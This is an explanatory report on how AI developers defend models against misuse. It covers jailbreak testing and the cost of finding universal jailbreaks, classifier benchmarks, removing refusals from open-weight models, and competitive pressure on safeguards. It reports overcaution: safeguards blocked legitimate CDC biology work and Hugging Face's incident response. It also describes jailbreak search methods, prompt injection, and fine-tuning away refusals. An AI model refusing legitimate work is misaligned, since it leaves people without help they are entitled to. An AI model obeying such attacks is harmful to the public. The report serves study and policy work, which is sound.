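OpenAI never introduced a rule like Anthropic's. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), it promised to keep zero data retention for eligible businesses that connect their software to its models. According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI said that some recent releases had required customers to let AI providers keep sensitive content, and that this could conflict with the customers' obligations. OpenAI did not name Anthropic, but the description fits Anthropic's June rule.

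OpenAI nevertheless agreed that some dangers become visible only across many requests. It responded with Private Safety Processing, which also uses software to scan records for patterns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes two versions, one in which the records stay on the customer's systems and another in which OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer controls the keys. If the software finds a possible problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity but not what anyone wrote.

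OpenAI can act against an account based on that signal. A customer can appeal, but may have to show OpenAI some of the private conversations to prove the decision wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI had not explained how the system would handle false positives. A customer could therefore lose staff time, privacy or access to the model each time the signal is wrong.

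OpenAI's promise also has limits. According to its developer documentation, customers who use the new system with zero retention must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention. The two companies' plans are therefore more alike than their announcements suggest, although OpenAI did not make customers give up zero retention while it developed the new system.

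Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and within three months of introducing the rule, Anthropic offered eligible customers a way to avoid it. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presents the change as a response to customer pushback and notes that it came after OpenAI's announcement.

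OpenAI's announcement cannot have been the original reason for EFS. One day after OpenAI's post, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was working on such a system, and a group of large American banks had already spent months helping to design it. Customer complaints might have been enough to start the project, since those customers could keep using older Claude models with zero retention instead of upgrading.

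Rivals probably had more influence on how long Anthropic could make customers wait. The company could have kept the 30-day rule until EFS was ready, but it temporarily allowed zero retention instead. Once OpenAI had promised to preserve zero retention, a bank had a stronger reason to switch to OpenAI than to wait. The dates suggest that OpenAI influenced Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic has not given this as its reason and may have decided before OpenAI made its promise.

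If competition forced the change, it temporarily weakened one of Anthropic's defences. But it may also have led to a better defence, because banks that would never have accepted the June rule may now agree to monitoring. OpenAI also plans to add pattern detection for customers whose requests it previously checked one by one.

### Vetted users and restricted models

Redwood Research's plan for biology separates ordinary users from vetted ones, much as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Redwood Research would remove dangerous knowledge from the main model, while Anthropic leaves it in both models and relies on classifiers to keep Fable users from reaching it. As the classifiers improve, Fable can answer more harmless biology questions. But a person who jailbreaks Fable can reach knowledge that the main model in Redwood Research's plan would not have.

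Anthropic has used this arrangement for three generations, putting Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on general sale but offering the matching Mythos models only to approved partners. Its trusted access programmes include Project Glasswing for cybersecurity and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. FIS, whose systems move money between financial institutions, says it uses Glasswing to test Anthropic's most advanced models against its own systems. Such work can involve penetration testing requests that Fable's safeguards would send to a weaker model.

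OpenAI also restricts access to some of a model's abilities. In September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model in the "critical" category for cyber capabilities. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get those capabilities in full. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the company plans to widen access and relax some of the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

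This kind of restriction costs less than withholding a whole model. Since Fable's launch, Anthropic has been able to sell most of Mythos's abilities to everyone, and it gives up sales mainly in security and biology.

At launch, Anthropic put the share of Fable 5 sessions that triggered safeguards at under 5%. If those sessions were worth as much as the others and Anthropic had lost all the revenue from them, the loss would have been less than 5% of the model's sales. The real loss from those sessions was probably smaller, because many customers accepted a fallback. But this rough estimate leaves out the cost of vetting, as well as lost sales to security firms and laboratories that never subscribed because they expected the model to refuse their work.

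Vetting can be slow or hard to get for small organisations. Anthropic tells customers who want a restricted model to contact their account team, and its page about these models gives no timetable. A large bank probably has an account team already, but an independent security researcher may not. Delays also matter more when the work is urgent. A laboratory planning a year-long project can wait several weeks for approval, but a hospital under cyberattack needs help the same day.

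Ordinary users face fewer checks. After the government order in June, *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) described a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around the most capable AI systems. Checking every user's passport would make it harder for banned users to return, but would also turn away some legitimate users and leave the developer with more sensitive data to protect.

Identity checks also do little against stolen accounts. In a September threat report, Anthropic described an attack on about 50 organisations in which AI agents divided up the work and kept stolen login details between sessions. A vetted account is especially valuable to a thief because it has fewer safeguards, so the developer still has to monitor approved users. Anthropic's temporary zero-retention option covers the Fable models but not Mythos, so vetted partners get fewer refusals but may have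 less privacy.

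## Why are some developers' defences so much weaker than others'?

If one developer refuses or bans an attacker, the attacker can try another developer's model. Strong defences at one company therefore protect the public less if a rival sells an equally capable model with weak defences. In July 2026 FAR.AI published a test that used the same attacks on leading models from four large American companies. Two of the models withstood every attack, while hundreds of attacks succeeded against the other two.

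### FAR.AI's test

Timm and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They prepared 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with no stated motive, and half made the harmful purpose obvious.

The team then built 1,500 attacks from its collection of 67 jailbreak techniques. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. Running every attack on every request and model would have taken more than two million queries, so the team discarded weak attacks early. An attack had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a field, and then on at least half of 24 others, before the team tried it on all 72. It counted as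 universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

Three automated graders checked each answer. An answer counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. These criteria matter because some models now reply to dangerous questions with safety advice, which a cruder grader could wrongly count as compliance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
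|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated at over $14,200) |

The counts include any attack that was universal in at least one field. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks met that standard, so someone with similar experience would need little searching to find one. The team also tested two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in either.

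### How to estimate the cost of a jailbreak

The averages of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to make sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled what such an attacker would spend:

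cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack tested × attacks tested

The imagined attacker picks attacks at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, the attacker tries that attack on 95 more. If 10% of attacks pass the first check, the average is 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack, instead of 103 if every attack were tested fully. If one attack in 20 is universal, finding it takes about 350 requests, or $70 at an assumed 20 cents each. The estimate is raised when a model's successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

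By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok costs between $102 and $206, depending on the field, and one for Gemini costs between $307 and $581. The team found no universal biology jailbreak for either model. The order of the four models stayed the same however the researchers varied their assumptions, but the order of the fields is less stable. For Grok, cyberattacks were the cheapest field to jailbreak by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four weak fields in the model of a single attacker.

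When a search finds no working attack, the researchers can only estimate the minimum cost of finding one. If three in every 1,000 attacks worked, the chance that 1,000 random attacks would all fail is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, they can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to test more than 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each attack gives the minimum average cost, though a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

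The $14,200 minimum is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every field, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so these defences may not be equally strong. FAR.AI's headline gap of "over a hundredfold" compares an average from the random search with a minimum from the model. If both figures come from the model, the gap with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 69-fold to 139-fold for Grok and at least 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini, depending on the field.

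### Limits of the comparison

FAR.AI used only fixed attacks from one toolkit, and one person designed all the expert-guided ones. An attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal could do better, especially against the strongest models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Gleave estimates that a determined expert could break OpenAI's or Anthropic's defences in weeks. The universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that emerged by early August is consistent with his estimate.

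The dollar figures also measure what someone who already has FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that they are not market prices. An attacker without the tools would have to build them first, while one who finds a working jailbreak on a forum might pay nothing.

Grading errors add to the uncertainty, and probably made the counts for Grok and Gemini too low. FAR.AI staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If misses were random, an attack that really worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on only about 73%, just short of counting as universal.

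The errors also differed by model, with false alarms ranging from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.6% for Gemini. The reviewers found no real successes among 100 answers from Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, so they could not measure how often the graders would miss one from those models. They also did this check before testing Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. Errors of this size could change the exact counts but could hardly turn hundreds of jailbreaks into none.

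Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. FAR.AI's method leaves room for this objection, since its graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether the instructions would work. xAI did not reply to a journalist's request for comment. FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but does not seem to have published a second edition.

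### Other tests of the same developers

Other organisations have found similar differences with different methods. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* covers 15 closed models from five companies. When testers could adapt over several turns of conversation, their success rate ranged from 8% to 88% across the models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports rates of 11% to 16% for Anthropic's models, nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode.

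When the same Grok model reasoned through each request before answering, the success rate of attacks fell to about 43%. Reasoning uses more computing and makes customers wait longer, so a developer that leaves it off by default saves money and time but gets a weaker defence. Reasoning alone is not enough, however, because FAR.AI got past Grok 4.5's defences even at its highest reasoning level.

Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's smaller models, had the lowest rate in Cisco's test, about 8%. It was not the strongest model against single prompts, but the result suggests that a developer can defend a small model well. Davies' comparison for the UK AI Security Institute also found only a weak link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks.

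The gap may also have narrowed since July. F5, a company that sells security products, scores models from 0 to 100 on resistance to common attacks. In July 2026, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 (F5 Labs, 2026). In August, Fable 5 entered the ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5 Labs, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). But in a later table that includes models released in late September, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 (F5 Labs, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*).

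If that score reflects a general improvement, xAI closed most of the gap within months. Or xAI may have trained the model against well-known attacks but left it open to less familiar ones. Repeating FAR.AI's test on Grok 4.7 would help show which is true.

### Is a weak defence a choice?

FAR.AI explains the gap by saying that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already defend against each class. It bases its proposed minimum standard for the industry on this argument.

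The low cost of finding the weaknesses supports FAR.AI's explanation. Its random searches of Grok and Gemini cost less than $9,000 together, which xAI or Google could easily afford. Google also has small models, and already uses probes informed by Kramár and colleagues' cyberattack research in live versions of Gemini. Yet when Timm and colleagues sent Gemini 3.1 Pro their cyber requests undisguised, Google's systems blocked none of them before the model began to answer, though the model itself then refused them. Google may use its probes only on other versions of Gemini, or only to flag conversations for later review.

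Biology provides more direct evidence. Google and xAI each blocked more than 80% of the undisguised biology requests before the model began to answer, but almost none of the explosives requests. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both models in the other four fields, but none in biology. Both companies could evidently build a defence that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in one field.

xAI's progress between two versions was just as uneven. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more. xAI therefore improved the defence that was already its strongest, while the rest stayed weak.

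Gleave gives reasons for starting with biology. Developers' voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and a defence takes about a year of repeated testing before it is ready for customers. Biology also has a clearer boundary between dangerous and ordinary knowledge than chemistry, where public treaties already list the weapons and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which overlaps heavily with ordinary industry. Chemistry is therefore harder to defend without blocking legitimate work, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the same chemistry attacks.

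A late start could therefore explain part of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic had introduced layered defences by July 2025, a year before FAR.AI's test. A developer that began six months later might have had only its biology defences ready. But Google and xAI were selling highly capable models during that time, so starting late was largely a decision about priorities.

Gleave also says that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a serious universal jailbreak, one developer may treat it as an emergency while another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". He does not name the developers, and his organisation campaigns for stronger safeguards, so this is weaker evidence than the test results. It is consistent, though, with the large differences that he and Barton-Cooper found in how developers handle jailbreak reports.

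Google's record on a different kind of misuse suggests that a developer's priorities can also change between model versions. FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people of extreme views, and reported the results to the developers. Its 2025 review, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, says that after that, Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer such attempts, as did newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request for this kind of persuasion, without a jailbreak. Google had either lost the earlier improvement in the new model or stopped treating it as important.

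Google does very well on another security problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping to take control of an AI agent that reads it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time. Gemini 4 is newer than the model FAR.AI tested, so Google may have improved its misuse defences too. But the incentives also differ. Prompt injection harms the paying customer whose agent misbehaves, while the victims of a weapon or cyberattack are mostly other people, so a company could reasonably expect more sales from preventing prompt injection than from preventing misuse.

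A developer might also accept weaker defences to avoid blocking harmless work. FAR.AI did not measure false refusals, so its ranking is incomplete. Fable 5's safeguards blocked every undisguised harmful request before the model began to answer, but at the time they also sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model.

Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the same dilemma between blocking misuse and allowing legitimate work. OpenAI executives were reluctant to have their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Google and xAI could make a similar case for blocking less. Judging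 that case would require sending harmless professional requests to all four developers' models and comparing the refusals.

Wide safety margins are also a poor solution for cyberattacks. Gleave notes that writing malicious software can closely resemble writing an operating system driver, and that AI developers earn much of their revenue from programmers. Yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted FAR.AI's attempts to get help with cyberattacks, and both companies still sell programming tools. The overlap between malicious and legitimate programming limits how good any cyber defence can be, but it does not explain why Grok and Gemini did so much worse than their rivals.

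FAR.AI's claim is therefore convincing for Google and xAI, if "choice" includes starting late and accepting less robustness in return for fewer blocked requests. FAR.AI did not test any small developers, which have fewer choices.

### What can a small developer do?

The fixed costs of a defence are hardest for small developers to afford. Suppose a basic safeguards team has ten people and costs $4 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company earning $20 million, but 0.02% for one earning $20 billion. A small company may also have nobody who can judge whether an answer about nerve agents is dangerous.

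Published methods reduce this burden. A small developer can read how Anthropic writes rules, generates training examples and combines a probe with a larger classifier. It can also download a small model to train as a classifier. It can read the internal activity that a probe needs if it trained its main model itself or runs one it has downloaded. FAR.AI filled gaps in its expertise by hiring two specialist companies to review its technical requests, and a developer could do the same.

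Even with the published papers, a developer still has to make its own training data, set thresholds, and connect the classifier to its service. Gleave suggests that large developers could share their collections of dangerous requests, their methods for generating more, and a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. This would save smaller companies a lot of work, though the collections could also help attackers if they leaked.

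The quickest option is a ready-made classifier. Several companies sell them or offer them as free downloads, but the main independent comparison found that they worked poorly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a set of tests that the AI safety organisation CeSIA ran in January and February 2025 on products including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, Nvidia's NeMo and Meta's Prompt Guard. CeSIA used 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, a third borderline and a third harmless, and then disguised them in more than 5,000 ways.

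Some products responded to the wording of known jailbreaks rather than to harmful content. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it contained that wording, but often allowed a direct question about making a bomb. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as CBRN weapons and hacking. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks, but its detection rate fell to zero when the testers used a simple text encoding. Every product missed at least 20% of harmful prompts in at least one category.

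CeSIA got better results by asking a general model, such as GPT-4o, whether a prompt was harmful. Half the score depended on avoiding false alarms on harmless prompts, so the general models did not score better just by flagging everything. CeSIA also tried a vote among three models, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. That test had only 100 prompts, so the improvement may have come from as few as two or three prompts.

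The comparison was somewhat unfair to products designed to spot jailbreaks, because it also tested them on direct questions, though CeSIA argues that a company using them would face both kinds of request. Vendors may also have set their products to flag few requests, since customers complain about false alarms. Either way, a small developer who buys one of these products and assumes that it covers weapons and cyberattacks is less protected than they think.

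These results are old for a fast-moving field, and a newer independent test of the same breadth is hard to find. Newer products may be much better. OpenAI, for example, has since released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that judges text against any written policy the developer gives it. CeSIA could not test Anthropic's classifiers because Anthropic did not make them available to outsiders, so a small developer could not have bought them either.

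Asking a general model to check every message is easy to set up but expensive to run, and cheaper designs take more engineering. This trade-off is harder for a small developer than it was for Anthropic, because a small developer has fewer engineers to spare and must spread their salaries over fewer customers.

A company that builds its product on another developer's closed model can avoid much of this work, since that developer's defences normally still apply. If it downloads a model instead, it has to provide any defences outside the model. FAR.AI left downloadable models out of its first leaderboard because it had not settled on a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a downloadable model.

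## Do models with freely downloadable weights undercut defended ones?

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. The strongest come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Most of the defences described so far work only while the developer controls the machines that run the model, which it no longer does once someone downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere. If attackers and frustrated customers can both switch to such a model, the defences on closed models may achieve less than one would expect from their cost.

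### Why most defences disappear after download

A company that rents out an open-weight model can still run classifiers around it, but a user running their own copy can leave them out. The developer also has no logs of that user's activity to search and no account to close. In September 2026, Anthropic said that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that it had banned the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover this use partly because it oversees the systems its models run on.

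Releasing a model's weights is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that finds a serious weakness in a closed model can patch it or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

Refusal training stays in the weights, but users can train it away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI continued training the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability to answer hard science questions. People have published "uncensored" versions of many other open models, so an attacker may not need to do the training.

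Some models with freely downloadable weights have few effective safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request. According to The Decoder, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not block any of the offensive cyber work in tests by AISI and its American counterpart.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

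A user cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with and without material related to biological weapons.

Their filter is a cascade, like the classifiers that Anthropic runs on live traffic. A simple program looks for listed terms such as "pathogen" and keeps any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main training data. A small trained classifier reads the rest. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,900 chip-hours, and the classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. That share should be smaller for larger models, because the computing needed for filtering depends only on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also grows with model size.

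To test how long the protection lasts, the researchers trained the finished models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier defences usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for 10,000 steps, and training on harmless text did not weaken that resistance.

The result is less impressive when measured in money. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The models withstood these attacks, so breaking them would cost more, but a serious attacker could spend far more than $100. The test also measured knowledge with exam-style questions, which are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

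Filtering may also make models less useful to legitimate users, but how much is uncertain. The stricter filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the keyword program had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of performance on subjects unrelated to biology. But their models were much weaker than commercial ones, so the experiment does not show how much useful medical or research ability a leading model would lose.

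O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers to test what happens when a user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. An attacker with the right documents could therefore still use such a model to interpret them, though the researchers note that the attacker could also read those documents without a model.

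Partial filtering of training data may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Filtering helps even less against cyberattacks, because hacking and programming overlap so much.

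### Training a model to resist tampering

After training, developers can also try to make dangerous knowledge hard to use or recover. In circuit breaking, the developer trains small additions to the model that scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects and leave its activity on harmless subjects unchanged. This costs much less than training a new model. It also covers one gap left by filtering, since models with circuit breaking did badly on the biology questions even when the prompt included the answer.

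However, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained these models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the defence by accident. Another method, called TAR, trains the model against simulated tampering. The team decided against it because it is delicate and needs a lot of computing, and because earlier studies had found that it weakened models' fluency and other abilities without reliably stopping attackers.

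Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked best against most attacks. But every defence, including the combination, failed when the models were retrained on biology and also given the relevant text.

Even a much better method would work for only a limited time, because nobody would pay more to break a defence than to train an equivalent model from scratch, and training gets cheaper every year. If the cost of a given amount of training fell fourfold each year, a defence that cost $640,000 to remove today would cost $10,000 to remove in three years. *Deep Ignorance* tested only one fairly small model size, so it is also unclear whether larger models would be harder to tamper with.

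### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can tamper with its own model before release to see how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. It assumed an attacker who had technical skill and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

After removing the refusals, Wallace and colleagues trained one version to do biology with a web browser, using expert-written material and laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find. They trained a second version on hacking competitions. On a set of questions about planning biological attacks, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. The altered model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols.

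In biology, the altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and about as well as o3 on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. It scored slightly higher than other open models on some measures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the unaltered version.

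OpenAI has not published what the test cost. A developer that matched the attacker's budget in that test would need at least $1 million for computing, plus experts to write the material, which is a lot for a small company. Failing the test could do the developer the most harm, because it would then have to cancel or delay the release. OpenAI decided for itself whether to release its model, and it had an interest in doing so.

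A worst-case test also doesn't measure the risk from later models or better tampering methods. OpenAI gave extra weight to how much gpt-oss would add to the abilities of existing open models. That is reasonable for one release, but a series of developers could each pass by releasing a model slightly more capable than the ones before it. On a general capability index from the research organisation Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released eight months later, scores about 152.

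### The argument that closed defences are pointless

If an open model can do what an attacker wants, blocking the request on a closed model only sends the attacker to the open one, which may also be cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models did not always get as far through it.

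Open-weight models can already do some of the tasks that closed developers worry about. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before their users receive the update, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Blocking this kind of work in a closed model now does little to stop an attacker who has $1,000 and knows how to run an open one.

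The technique that Amazon researchers used on Fable 5 in June is a smaller example. Anthropic found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did not say how much guidance it gave the other models, and a model can find a flaw more easily when it is told where to look.

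If the finding is right, it greatly reduces the value of blocking that task. In the earlier example, where a wrong block cost $1 and a harmful answer $10,000, the threshold for blocking was a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. But only the damage added by the closed model counts. If an attacker could do 99% of the damage with an open model, the closed model's answer would add $100, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 100. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks applies the same idea, yet the company chose to block the Amazon technique.

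### How much time the defences buy

The argument does not apply to tasks that open models cannot yet do. Several organisations have estimated how far behind these models are by comparing their release dates with those of the closed models they match. The most recent estimate, from October 2026, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Who measured | What they measured | Lag of the best open models |
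|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its figures the gap has narrowed. Barry used a different measure, so his longer estimate does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened again. AISI relies more on its short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

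A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that its July results do not predict when open models will match them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

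AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose that in June a closed model gains a new ability to find software flaws, and an open model matches it in December. If the closed model's defences work, vetted defenders have six months to find and fix the most serious flaws. Without those defences, attackers would have the same ability from June.

The developer therefore has to build new defences for each new ability, and gets only a few months of benefit before open models catch up. It can relax old blocks once they no longer protect anyone, which would reduce false refusals. Those months help most where defenders can act quickly. Software companies can release a patch within days, but a hospital may take months to install it, and new vaccines or protective equipment usually take even longer.

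Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks the benefit is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

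*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert thinks their effort looks like "the system working". Disclosures alone cannot show how much of the wave came from open models, but the strain suggests that defenders would struggle to make full use of even a six-month lead.

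### Have customers switched because of refusals?

The clearest case is Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into its servers in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models. According to CBS News, the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face needed help urgently and turned to open models, including GLM-5.2, for reasons unrelated to price.

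Some security firms have a similar motive. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their company, Hacktron, compared open and closed models on the same code because they wanted to depend less on closed models, which a government might restrict or a developer might weaken with hidden guardrails. They minded explicit refusals like Fable's less, because they at least know the model will not do the work. However, they had not necessarily switched to open models, and they still found the best closed models ahead.

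Price gives many more customers a reason to leave defended models. OpenCode's *Compare AI models* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $0.95 and $4 for Kimi K2.7 Code. Defences explain little of that difference. Even if they added 25% to the cost of running Fable, and Anthropic raised its prices by the same percentage, Fable's input price without them would be $8, still more than eight times Kimi's.

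Open models have also become good enough for the switch to make sense. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth. Privacy is another reason to switch, since a bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to let the developer keep its data.

No public figures appear to show how many customers switch to open models because of price and how many because of refusals. Price is probably the more common reason, because every customer pays but most programmers rarely encounter refusals. A company that switches over price may move all of its routine work, while one frustrated by refusals can send only the blocked tasks to an open model and keep using Claude for the rest. Anthropic would then lose little revenue, but some of the most sensitive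 security work would happen where no model developer can monitor it.

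## Why might competition push developers to weaken their defences?

The developer of a closed model keeps control of its defences, unlike the developer of an open-weight one. It could switch off its classifiers to save money and refuse fewer customers. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive warned that competition might push companies to do this.

Developers pay for their own classifiers, which Amodei said came close to 5% of inference costs on some Claude models and cut into Anthropic's margins. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality. Some companies had no classifiers, and nothing obliged the others to keep theirs. Amodei feared that this could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by removing its defences whatever its rivals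 do, even though all the companies would be better off if everyone kept their defences.

Amodei's two terms, "externality" and "prisoner's dilemma", describe different problems. An externality can lead a company to spend too little on defences even if it has no competitors. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that the companies themselves would prefer everyone to keep their defences. Amodei has a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to pay the same costs. Whether he is right depends on how much a company saves by weakening its defences, how many customers it wins and how much it risks.

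### A two-firm example

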